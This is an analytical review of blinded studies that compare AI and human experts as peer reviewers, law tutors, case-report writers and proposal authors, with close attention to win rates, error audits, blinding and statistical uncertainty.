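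In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026) praises much of the study but finds a result so close to 100% suspicious in itself, since social research rarely produces one. But a win rate that high doesn't require an enormous difference in quality. If one side's reviews nearly always cover more topics, and the judge consistently rewards coverage, that side will win nearly every time. The scores are a better guide to the size of GPT-5.5's preference, because the win rate measures how consistent that preference was.

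### Attempts to explain the preference away

King and Worthington tested several other explanations, again with AI judges. To check whether Claude's lead with GPT-5.5 as judge came from its style, they had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style while keeping the arguments the same. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their mean score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. If style had been the main reason for Claude's lead, the rewritten reviews should have done better. But if Claude lost some of the specialists' technical points in rewriting, that could have cancelled out a gain from better style.

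Length was another possible explanation. King and Worthington found 44 pairs in which the reviews were about equally long, and the AI review won all 44. The human reviews also won none when they looked only at the top-scoring 40% of human reviews, or only at the 28 pairs in which the human review came closest. The highest-scoring human review was 0.7 points behind the AI's.

Finally, they used Claude and GPT models in turn as reviewer and judge. Over 416 comparisons, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model judged, and the human review usually ranked last of five. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.5, although AI judges can share preferences that human experts don't have.

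### Checking the claims

GPT-5.5 made its overall choices from the reviews alone, so it could have favored reviews with confident but false criticisms. King and Worthington therefore ran a separate audit of the matched AI reviews and the human reviews. They split each review into specific claims, hid who had made them, and had an AI model check each one against the draft. A claim counted as wrong only if the draft contained evidence against it. For example, a claim that the author had run no robustness checks would be wrong if the draft's fifth section described them.

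| | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 1,039 | 956 |
| Assessed as incorrect | 57 (5.5%) | 152 (15.9%) |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 37.1% | 64.2% |

The human error rate was almost three times as high as the AI's. The 1,039 AI assessments cover only 959 distinct claims, as EconoTimes notes. The AI reviews of the ten drafts with two human reviews may have been counted twice, which, at roughly eight claims each, would explain the extra 80. This double counting would hardly affect the comparison.

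Claims in the same review are not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands a draft may make several related mistakes. The last row of the table therefore counts each review once. The difference in that row is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

King and Worthington also tested the AI model that the audit relied on. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claims as false. The researchers also planted 258 sentences whose meaning they had reversed by changing a few words. The model caught all of them and did not reject any of 258 true sentences.

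This is strong evidence that Claude described the drafts more accurately than the specialists did. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the criticism. Claims that the model could not verify counted toward the total but not as errors, so a vague reviewer would have had a lower error rate than a precise one. A true claim can also be trivial. According to 字母榜, King and Worthington themselves joke that an AI reviewer may accept that 2 + 2 = 4 but object that the author never defined the plus sign.

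The audit of claims covered only the matched reviews. For the tuned reviews, King and Worthington checked the references instead. Claude had cited 651 works with an identifying number that could be looked up in a database, and all of them existed. In a sample of 100 citations whose use they could assess, 99 fitted the point Claude was making.

### How the three editors voted

In the much smaller human part of the test, three former editors of leading journals each judged the same ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors did not know an AI model had written one review in each pair, so they had little reason to look for the AI review.

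The three editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. 新智元 reports that they agreed with one another 80% of the time and that one of them never chose a human review. Three editors judging ten pairs gives 30 comparisons between editors, so 80% agreement means six disagreements. Each two-to-one split produces two disagreements, so the editors must have split on three pairs.

If nobody called a tie, the remaining four votes went to human reviews, and all four fell on those three pairs:

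| Votes for the AI review | Votes for the human review | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

By majority vote, the AI won nine of the ten pairs. If the editors had no preference, one side would win at least nine of the ten about 2% of the time.

新智元 also emphasises that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 (87%) more often than with one another (80%). This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, so a judge that always picked it without reading either review would also have agreed with them 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, and may have done so on all ten of these pairs.

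The editors' votes were so lopsided that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance, and they agreed only slightly more often than that (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.16). The low alpha doesn't undermine the one-sided win rate, but it means the test provides little evidence that the editors could identify the particular drafts on which the specialist had done better.

If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate would be about 69% to 96%. They cover only ten pairs, and accounting for that widens the interval to roughly 65% to 97%. The wider interval applies to these three editors judging more pairs of the same kind.

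A claim about editors in general is much less certain. According to the reconstruction, the AI reviews' win rates with the three editors were either 100%, 80% and 80% or 100%, 90% and 70%. A simple confidence interval for a sample of three people has a lower end of 58% in the first case and 49% in the second. The best guess is still that most editors would prefer the AI reviews, since all three leaned that way, but a fourth and fifth editor would have added more information than another fifty pairs.

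### The objections

Heng Li, a computational biologist, objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they could not judge the scientific depth of the reviews (Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*). EconoTimes reports that the editors had not read the drafts at all. Without a close reading, an editor can tell whether a criticism is clear and sounds important, but not whether it is right.

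King and Worthington have a partial reply. Dolan reports that when they later gave GPT-5.5 the full draft along with the two reviews, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The audit also suggests that reading the drafts would have exposed more mistakes by the specialists than by Claude. So not having read the drafts probably didn't cause the editors to miss many false claims by the AI. They could still have missed a difference in depth. A specialist's short remark that a whole approach has already failed elsewhere might look unimpressive to someone who doesn't know the draft or the field, and neither the GPT-5.5 result nor the audit addresses this. The obvious remedy is to have editors read the drafts and judge again.

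The editors may not have been specialists in the drafts' subjects either. Erz reports that other researchers see strong indications of this. It would be surprising if the editors had been specialists, since the ten pairs were randomly sampled from a service that covers many kinds of research. Journal editors often have to judge reviews from outside their own specialism, so the test resembles that part of their job, but it is less informative about which review a specialist would prefer.

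Erz raises two further problems, crediting Per Engzell, Lauren Donohue and others with finding them. One is that nearly all the drafts were quantitative. King and Worthington describe the collection as ranging from statistical and mathematical work to purely qualitative studies, which can be true even if very few of the drafts were qualitative. A high overall win rate would then be little evidence of how well Claude reviews, say, an interview study or a work of political theory. King and Worthington accept that more evidence is needed to know whether the results hold beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences.

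The other objection concerns the seven areas, which Erz states were produced by a language model and never compared with categories drawn up by people. Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas. If a model did produce them, they may favour topics that AI reviews routinely cover. This objection matters much more for the separate results by area than for the editors' choices.

Length is a more serious problem for the editors' verdict than the paper's checks suggest. For GPT-5.5, King and Worthington matched pairs for length and rewrote reviews, but the editors' ten pairs are too few to repeat either check. Only about a third of all pairs were similar in length, so most of the editors' pairs probably were not. In the NeurIPS trial, adding useless text to a review raised its scores considerably. That effect was too small to produce an 87% win rate by itself, but it could account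 for part of it.

King and Worthington also disclosed a conflict of interest, because they helped create and run rapidPeer. This is unlikely to have biased them towards AI, since the result is unflattering to the service's human reviewers.

None of these objections makes it likely that the specialists' reviews were really better by the test's standards. Erz himself believes AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. His main disagreement is about what peer review is for. Turner accepts the results as evidence about helping authors improve a paper, but wants an accountable editor to decide what a journal should publish. The test did not cover that decision, yet the paper discusses changes to journal policy, including a requirement that authors submit their paper with an AI review and a letter explaining where they disagree with the review.

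### Tests with other papers and other judges

King and Worthington's introduction summarises the opposite results of two 2026 studies of medical manuscripts. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal. The editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the human reviews lower than those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. This supports the Harvard result in a different field, using submissions to a working journal. But there were only two editors, and their ratings on the seven criteria were probably not independent.

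Rajakumar and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviewers' reports on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. The human reports raised more detailed and more varied points. This finding concerns the reviews' content rather than blinded raters' preferences, so it does not directly contradict the cardiology result.

*Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?* (Pichappan and Pichappan, 2025), an older comparison, also favoured human reviewers. It collected 141 reviews of 62 computing manuscripts and used 12 quality criteria. Five experts gave the human reviews a mean score of 3.98 and the AI reviews 3.15. The study deserves little weight because the AI reviewers included ChatGPT 3.5, which was already well out of date, and it is unclear how well the source of each review was hidden.

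| Study | Items | AI reviewers | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | 124 drafts, mainly social science | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, and three former editors on ten pairs | AI preferred in nearly all pairs by GPT-5.5 and in 87% of judgements by the editors |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40 cardiology manuscripts | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Two blinded editors | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
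| Rajakumar and colleagues | 119 *BMJ Open* articles | ChatGPT | Comparison of the points raised | Human reports more detailed and varied |
| Pichappan and Pichappan | 62 computing manuscripts | Four, including ChatGPT 3.5 | Five experts | Human reviews scored higher |

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that newer models write better reviews. It fits the worst AI result, which involved ChatGPT 3.5, and the best, which involved the most capable model in the table. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result because of earlier research on weaker models. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence, because they found clear differences between AI models on the same papers.

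The setup around a model matters too, as Claude's improvement on sources shows. Everyday AI reviews may come from hasty prompts. 字母榜 describes an analysis, published in April 2026, in which the editors of the journal *Organization Science* examined more than 10,000 reviews and found that those written with heavy use of AI were harder to read and narrower. People wrote those reviews over several years with whatever tools they liked, so a carefully prompted Claude Opus 4.8 could still do much better.

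The quality of the human reviewers is a poor explanation for the different results. If it were the main reason, AI should have done worst against the strongest human reviews, but it did best against rapidPeer's well-paid specialists and worse against the reviewers at *BMJ Open*. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has argued that the fair comparison is with the median reviewer, who is tired, busy and unpaid (Turner describes his proposal). Claude would presumably have beaten that reviewer at least as easily.

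The number of human reviewers may matter more than their quality. Journals usually ask two or more people to review a paper, and together they will raise more varied points than any one of them. If Rajakumar and colleagues counted all the human reports on an article together, a comparison of variety would favour the humans even if ChatGPT's review was better than any single report. Each comparison at Harvard was between one human review and one AI review.

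The criterion probably also explains a good deal. RapidPeer's criterion is comprehensive suggestions that help an author revise, which suits an AI model because it doesn't tire. An AI reviewer can still do badly on a count of varied points if it raises the same kinds of issue about every paper. Claude could therefore win nearly every pair at Harvard while a group of specialists still noticed a wider range of problems.

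Even comprehensiveness isn't always an advantage. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. Authors who submit to a journal usually have to answer every point in a review, while authors who receive RapidPeer reviews can ignore any suggestion they don't find useful. An editor who had to send the review to an author and then read the replies might prefer a shorter one.

Who rates the reviews may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Editors favoured AI in both the Harvard and the cardiology tests. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But respondents to the AAAI-26 survey preferred AI reviews, labelled as such, on most criteria (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*), so authors don't always prefer human reviews. Some studies can't show whether the rater matters. One compared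 reviews by five AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with two human reviews of each journal submission, but a single editor did all the scoring, so the quality of the reviews can't be separated from that editor's taste.

Differences in the model and the criterion are the most likely reasons these studies disagree, but the studies also differ in other ways, including their field. A direct test would be to have a current model review the *BMJ Open* articles, then ask a dozen medical editors who have read the articles to compare each AI review with a single human report. If the editors preferred the AI reviews, the older model or the different criterion would explain the earlier result. If they preferred the human reports, the AI's success at Harvard would seem more likely to depend on the use of social science drafts or of editors who had not read them.

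## Blinded tests in law, medicine and research planning

Three other blinded tests used much the same design as the tests of peer reviews, but compared medical case reports, research proposals and answers to legal questions instead of evaluations of someone's work. The legal test had 16 expert raters, while the Harvard test had three. The medical and research proposal tests asked raters directly which texts a machine had written, which the Harvard test did not do.

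### Sixteen law professors

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who teach contract law from the same textbook. The professors first submitted questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, with ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal doctrines, how the law applies to invented facts, and the reasons for a rule. One question about invented facts was whether someone who promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can revoke the offer through a megaphone when the swimmers are halfway.

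Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. The researchers asked for concise answers that took no more than three minutes to write and, if possible, required no research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The researchers told both tools to aim for about 90 words per answer, based on sample answers the professors had supplied.

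Finally, the professors compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student. Ties were not allowed, and nobody judged their own answers. The professors made 2,918 comparisons of 754 pairs, so about four professors judged each pair. Some pairs contained answers from both models, so fewer than 2,918 comparisons were between a model and a professor.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors, average | Professors, range |
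|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (models against professors, professors against models) | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% | 2.96–51.15% |
| Rate of harm flags | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% | 1.00–39.75% |

The models' average win rate against the professors was 75.33%. All 16 raters preferred the models overall. The rater who favored them least chose them 56% of the time, and the median rater about 76%.

The fact that all 16 professors leaned towards the models is much stronger evidence about other experts than the Harvard result, where all three editors leaned towards AI. If 83% of contracts professors leaned towards the models, all 16 in a sample would do so about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably higher. The same calculation for three raters out of three gives only 37%. It assumes a random sample, but these 16 were volunteers from the 60 professors the researchers invited. Six of the 16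 taught at top-14 law schools, compared with seven of the 44 who did not take part. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford professor and co-author of the study, said in the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that many participants had not expected the models to come close.

The models did about equally well on all four kinds of question, with win rates between 73% and 77%. Access to the textbook didn't help NotebookLM, which lost to Gemini in about 60% of their direct comparisons.

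### Raters who also wrote the human answers

The professors were judging their colleagues' answers, and they appear to have co-authored the paper, which lists 16 authors from 14 law schools besides its Stanford team. One advantage of this arrangement is that the professors knew the subject well and had answered some of the same questions themselves, whereas the Harvard editors had not read the drafts under review. The professors also had little reason to favour a result that made their own profession look bad.

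But a professor who has just written ten hurried answers may recognise other people's hurried answers. The same 16 professors also wrote the human answers and served as the judges. A new group might write differently and prefer different answers, and either difference could change the win rate.

Because the same professors wrote and judged answers, Salinas and colleagues could check whether those whose own answers won often were less likely to choose the models' answers. They found no clear trend, although with 16 people only a strong relationship would have been visible.

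### Matching the best professor

The models had an average win rate of 75%, and no professor beat them by a clear margin. They won 97% of comparisons with the weakest professor's answers and 49% with the strongest professor's, which is effectively a tie. A test with only one of these professors could have shown anything from a near-total victory for the models to a draw.

The top professor probably came first partly through luck, which makes the tie slightly more impressive for the models.

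The tie is with replies the professor wrote in three minutes without research. Those conditions are a fair match for office hours, where many students would get such an answer. The tie is weak evidence of what the same professor could write with an afternoon and a library. RapidPeer's reviewers at Harvard, by contrast, were paid to review whole drafts.

### Harm flags

Raters could also flag either answer, or both, as poor enough to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of raters flagged each model answer and 12.06% flagged each professor answer. The share of answers that were actually harmful may differ.

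Like the "Both Bad" option that Zhao and colleagues allowed, the flags identify poor answers that a forced choice would hide. They also qualify the claim that the models matched the best humans, because the least-flagged professor had a rate of 1.00%, below both models. The most-flagged professor had a rate of almost 40%. A flag is one rater's opinion, and the raters didn't check each statement against the law, but contracts professors should notice most serious errors in a short answer to a first-year question.

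### Did the professors share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a common professional standard and did not just share a preference for AI answers. When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two kinds of question.

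The researchers compare these figures with a minimum level of agreement for each pair of answers:

minimum agreement = |1 − 2*p*|

Here *p* is the share of raters who chose the model. If three of four raters chose it, the minimum agreement is 50%, and the actual agreement is also 50%, because three of the six possible pairs of raters agree. If the raters split two against two, the minimum is zero and the actual agreement is a third. Observed agreement cannot fall below this minimum even if every rater chooses at random, so agreement above it is not evidence that the raters share a standard.

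The agreement expected by chance is a more useful benchmark. Two raters who each chose Gemini 75.92% of the time, regardless of the answers, would agree in 0.7592² + 0.2408² = 63% of cases. Agreement was well above 63% on policy questions and barely above it on doctrines and invented cases.

Other results in the study are better evidence that the raters shared a standard. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of the time, whereas they should all have lost about equally often if the raters shared only a liking for AI. Raters also tended to choose a colleague's answer more often when other raters had favoured that colleague. The professors probably did share a standard, but one professor's verdict on one pair was a noisy measure of it.

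### Length and style

The researchers used software to measure seven features of each answer, including its length, reading ease and use of legal references, and then predicted the winner from the differences between answers. Length was the strongest predictor. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had about a 65% chance of winning, up from an even chance. Answers that were easier to read, or that used teaching devices such as questions, won less often.

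The models won more comparisons than the seven measured features predicted. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains at least part of the difference. That is plausible, but the software only counted words and patterns, so it could have missed a smoother tone or a better order of ideas. Some of the effect of length may also reflect quality, since Nyarko's impression was that the models' answers were more complete and covered exceptions, while professors tended to go straight to the point. A repeat test with lengthened answers, like Yang and colleagues', would separate these explanations more directly.

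Blinding may have been imperfect too. The researchers standardised the formatting and, according to Nyarko, deleted disclaimers in which a model described itself as an AI. They left in phrases such as "great question" because the professors used them as well. No professor reported recognising the AI answers, but the researchers did not ask for guesses. Each professor also judged at least 150 pairs, and could have learned to spot patterns in the AI answers over that many comparisons.

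### Thirty-two clinicians and two questions

A medical case report describes an unusual patient so that other doctors can learn from the case. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that drafts such reports from clinical notes and images. Thirty-two clinicians, all with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports, each compared five pairs of reports. Every pair contained a published report and a report on the same patient by the strongest version of MedCaseAgent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each pair, the clinicians said which report they thought a language model had generated and, separately, which report they preferred.

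As in *Too Good to Be Real?*, the raters saw both questions together, so the first question may have prompted them to look for the machine-written text.

The main result is that 26 of the 32 clinicians, or 81%, identified the AI report in at most three of their five pairs. Chu and colleagues conclude that most clinicians could not consistently tell the reports apart. With only five pairs, this is an easy criterion to meet. If a clinician is right with probability *p* on each pair, then

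P(at most 3 of 5 correct) = 1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵

| How often a clinician is right | Chance of counting as unable to tell | Expected number out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 81% | 26 |
| 60% | 66% | 21 |
| 70% | 47% | 15 |
| 80% | 26% | 8 |

A clinician who can spot the AI report in 70% of pairs would still count as unable to tell almost half the time. The criterion also treats someone who is wrong on all five pairs as unable to tell, even though that person may see the difference clearly and have the labels backwards.

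The group result is more informative than the verdict on any one clinician. It is exactly what guessing would produce, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, and would be very surprising if the clinicians were typically right 70% of the time. However, it is consistent with a typical accuracy of 55%, and 60% is hard to rule out. The total number of correct guesses out of 160 would have allowed a more precise estimate, with a margin of error of about eight points, but the paper gives only the 26 of 32.

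It doesn't give a count for the preferences either. Chu and colleagues report that clinicians "more often" preferred the AI reports, which would be true whether they chose them 81 times out of 160 or 150 times. The AI also had an advantage, because the notes it worked from came from the published report, with the background and discussion removed, so the human authors had already decided which facts about the patient mattered.

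A second test removed that advantage. MedCaseAgent worked from the raw records of 30 hospital cases, and three experts assessed each case against those records. They gave its reports a mean quality score of 7.4 out of 10 and the clinicians' reports 7.5. The clinicians' reports were also slightly better at reconstructing the timeline and avoiding omissions. These small differences suggest that the two sets of reports were roughly equal in quality.

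### Eight physics projects

Recognition was much easier in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe (IPMU) in Japan. This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested hospital summaries. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher wrote a one-page proposal, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal.

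Four of the paper's authors, all senior postdocs or faculty members, reviewed the 32 proposals without knowing their sources. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Newer AI models did the same.

| Reviewer | Mean score, human proposals | Mean score, AI proposals | Human proposals recognised | AI proposals recognised |
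|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 | 72% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.72 | 4.24 | 100% | 67% |

The human reviewers clearly did better than guessing, but they were less reliable than the percentages make them appear. Three-quarters of the proposals were by AI, so the reviewers had many chances to mistake an AI proposal for a human one. Based on the percentages, they called a proposal human 43 times and were right 23 times. Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

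Liu and colleagues had tried to hide the sources by giving all proposals the same template and layout and using ChatGPT to correct the spelling and grammar of the human ones. The reviewers still noticed features such as citations to particular papers, laboratory slang ("donuts", "blobs") and realistic or suspiciously round timetables. Many of these are part of a proposal's substance. For example, a round timetable may reveal an AI, but it may also be a flaw, and removing it would improve the proposal. Complete blinding may therefore be impossible without changing the quality raters are supposed to judge.

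In the version that Liu and colleagues posted on IPMU's website, the sample human proposal for a project on cosmic inflation calls it an internship and plans 12 to 16 weeks of work. The brief did not tell the AI systems that it was an internship, and they planned 12, 15 and 20 months. A reviewer could spot the difference and might also mark the longer plans down, although only the human knew about the internship.

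The equal average scores are weak evidence that the proposals were equally good. With eight projects, the human average alone has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 or 0.4. The reviewers recognised most of the AI proposals, so prejudice against AI could also have hidden a real advantage of those proposals.

The average also obscures the fact that the human proposal was preferred in five of the eight projects. One human plan, on black holes, scored only 2.4 and pulled the human average down. Liu and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.95 between the human proposal's score and the AI's lead over it. Most of that correlation arises because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. If the AI averages had half the standard deviation of the human scores and were unrelated to them, the correlation would still be about −0.89.

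The AI reviewers preferred the AI proposals in all eight projects, which Liu and colleagues call a pro-AI bias. Sonnet 4.6 preferred them overall even though it failed to recognise a third of them as AI-written, and an AI reviewer that scored the proposals before guessing their sources gave similar results. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't seem to need to recognise a text as AI-written to favour it. Without an answer key, nobody can prove that the human scores were right, but the AI reviewers gave almost every AI proposal a clarity score close to the maximum, which suggests that they rewarded a tidy structure.

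### What carries over to evaluations

The legal test's design would suit peer reviews. Several experts could each review some of the same papers, then judge one another's reviews alongside the AI's. The results would show whether the AI beat the best reviewers or only the average one. Judges could also flag reviews as harmful if they would mislead an author. Tests of reviews should also report every guess judges make about whether an expert or the AI wrote a review. If a shared template and corrected grammar couldn't hide the source of a one-page proposal, they are unlikely to hide the source of a long review.

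The win rates don't carry over to reviews of papers. A contracts professor can judge a 90-word answer in under a minute from existing knowledge, whereas judging a review properly requires reading the paper it discusses. The tasks also demand different skills. Writing a case report means organising facts about a patient, and writing a proposal means setting out a plan, but reviewing means finding what is wrong with somebody else's work. The closest match is the set of legal questions about invented facts, where the models had to apply general rules to a new situation and won about 73% of the time. But all the relevant facts in those questions fitted into a paragraph and contained no planted mistakes.

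The AI reviewers' scores in the physics study are the exception, because they are automated evaluations of someone's work. The AI reviewers gave human proposals about the same scores as the human reviewers did, but scored AI proposals almost a point higher than the human reviewers did. A test that uses only human-written papers would miss that difference, so its results may not hold for a journal or funder that receives many submissions written with AI.

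## Expert checks of each criticism

Comparing two whole reviews doesn't show which of their criticisms are right, so researchers can split each review into single criticisms and have specialists judge each one. King and Worthington did part of this in their audit at Harvard, but they used an AI model instead of specialists and checked only for false claims.

Kim and colleagues had people check each criticism and judge its importance. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The papers had all appeared in *Nature* or a related journal, mostly *Nature Communications*, and the journals had published the original reviewers' reports. Earlier versions were also online, so the AI reviewers could read the manuscripts the human reviewers had seen.

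### Three questions about each criticism

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Kim and colleagues told them to raise only significant problems, at most five per paper, and to support each with quotations. The human reviewers had written for a journal with no such limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms per review, compared with 4.2 for the AI reviewers.

Each scientist assessed criticisms of papers in their own field. They first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated, with instructions to answer no if they had any doubt. One scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, although its claims were sound, because the evidence it cited had appeared two years after the paper. If a criticism passed, the scientist rated its significance as 2 (it would help improve the paper), 1 (minor but worth keeping, such as a typo) or 0 (better removed). If it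 scored 1 or 2, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism *fully positive* if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

A second scientist independently judged the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed with the first 86% of the time on correctness and 88% on evidence, but only 60% on significance. Cohen's kappa for correctness was just 0.28, mainly because most criticisms were judged correct. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Splitting a review into parts therefore makes it easier for experts to agree on correctness, but they still often disagree on significance.

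The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. The survey form labelled them "AI Reviewer 1", "AI Reviewer 2" and "AI Reviewer 3", and many of the scientists' comments refer to "the AI". Even without the labels, the format would have revealed the source, since each AI criticism had separate parts for the main point, the criterion and the evidence, while each human one was a single paragraph. The results are detailed expert opinions, but they don't come from a blinded test, and the labels may have raised or lowered the AI reviewers' scores.

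### Better on average, but less often correct

After judging the criticisms, each scientist chose the best and worst human reviewer of the paper. The table gives averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
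| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 clearly led the top-rated human on the combined measure, by about 3 to 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The smaller leads of Claude and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human. The Harvard audit favoured a newer Claude model, but it used a narrower definition of a wrong claim and didn't single out the best human reviewers.

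GPT-5.2's lead on the combined measure depends heavily on minor points in the human reviews. Human reviewers usually list typos and small corrections along with the major problems, and each minor point lowers their share of fully positive criticisms. Kim and colleagues argue that the limit of five criticisms set a stricter standard for the AI reviewers, and that averaging by paper removes the effect of unequal numbers. Averaging does prevent long reviews from dominating the result, but the minor points still lower the human reviewers' share.

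The published counts allow a rough check that excludes the criticisms the scientists judged correct but minor. Of the remaining criticisms, 85% of the top-rated humans' were fully positive, compared with 81% of GPT-5.2's. So GPT-5.2 led because it made fewer small points, as its instructions required. Fewer small points save an author some reading, but they aren't evidence that GPT-5.2 was better at finding serious problems.

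### Problems that no human raised

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. GPT-5.4 matched the criticisms, counting two as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. On a sample of 164 pairs, it agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

These new criticisms were correct about as often as the others (82% versus 84%), but fewer were highly significant. Since 48% of the new criticisms were fully positive, roughly one in eight of all AI criticisms was both new and fully positive.

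Some of the new criticisms came from reading the authors' computer code, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. One paper described a wireless health monitor that took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini found a half-second delay in the code, which would limit the device to about two readings a second. The scientist who judged the criticism wrote that the paper's core data were wrong if the authors had used that version of the code.

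### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 categories, and five categories accounted for nearly three-quarters of them:

- **Ignoring the norms of a field (54 comments).** Claude objected that an ecological model explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in its data. The scientist replied that 36% is impressive in ecology.
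- **Asking for too much (46).** Claude criticised a study of brain disorders for using gene data from healthy donors. The scientist agreed that this was a limitation, but the authors couldn't realistically fix it.
- **Reporting something as missing when it was there (37).** Claude wrote that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it.
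- **Repeating the other AI reviewers (28).**
- **Being vague or long-winded (24).** GPT-5.2 opened its review of a paper on MRI engineering with what the scientist described as six paragraphs on biological effects.

The less common complaints included misread figures (6) and inaccurate or invented quotations (5). Kim and colleagues suspect that the AI reviewers overlooked passages because they summarised earlier material when they ran out of room, and the summaries left out details. Newer models may overlook less. Learning what a field considers normal may be harder, since much of that knowledge isn't in the paper under review.

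The abstract overstates the evidence when it describes these as 16 recurring weaknesses that humans do not share. Two of the categories contain only one comment each. The analysis also excludes comments about human reviewers, so the counts don't show how often people made the same mistakes.

### Why the overall verdicts were less favourable

The same scientists gave 109 sets of verdicts on whole reviews, because some papers had two scientists. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as highly as the lowest-rated human review in 73.4% of cases, and at least as highly as the top-rated one in 48.6%. In just over half of cases, they rated it below the best human review, even though its individual criticisms scored better on average.

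The contrast is sharper for Claude. Its criticisms were fully positive slightly more often than the top-rated human's, but its reviews matched or exceeded that human's in only 32.1% of cases. Gemini's figure was 30.3%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, but its table and the project's own summary, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, both give Claude the higher one.)

Kim and colleagues write that the overall verdicts closely track the scores for single criticisms. GPT-5.2 ranks first among the AI reviewers on both measures, but the measures differ on whether it beat the top-rated human. This may be partly because the scientists chose the top-rated human by overall quality, which gives that person an advantage in a comparison of overall quality.

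The number of criticisms probably matters too. The top-rated human made about 10.4 criticisms per assessment, of which 5.0 were fully positive. GPT-5.2 made 4.1, of which 2.4 were fully positive. An author would get about twice as many good points from the human, along with many more minor ones. Because of the limit of five criticisms, we can't tell how many more good points GPT-5.2 could have found.

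An average also gives every criticism the same weight. The discovery that a wireless monitor may not have worked as described counts as one fully positive criticism, and so does a useful request for an extra analysis. A scientist comparing whole reviews can decide that the monitor problem matters more than all the other criticisms combined. One serious misreading can also make a scientist distrust the rest of a review, although it counts as only one item in the average.

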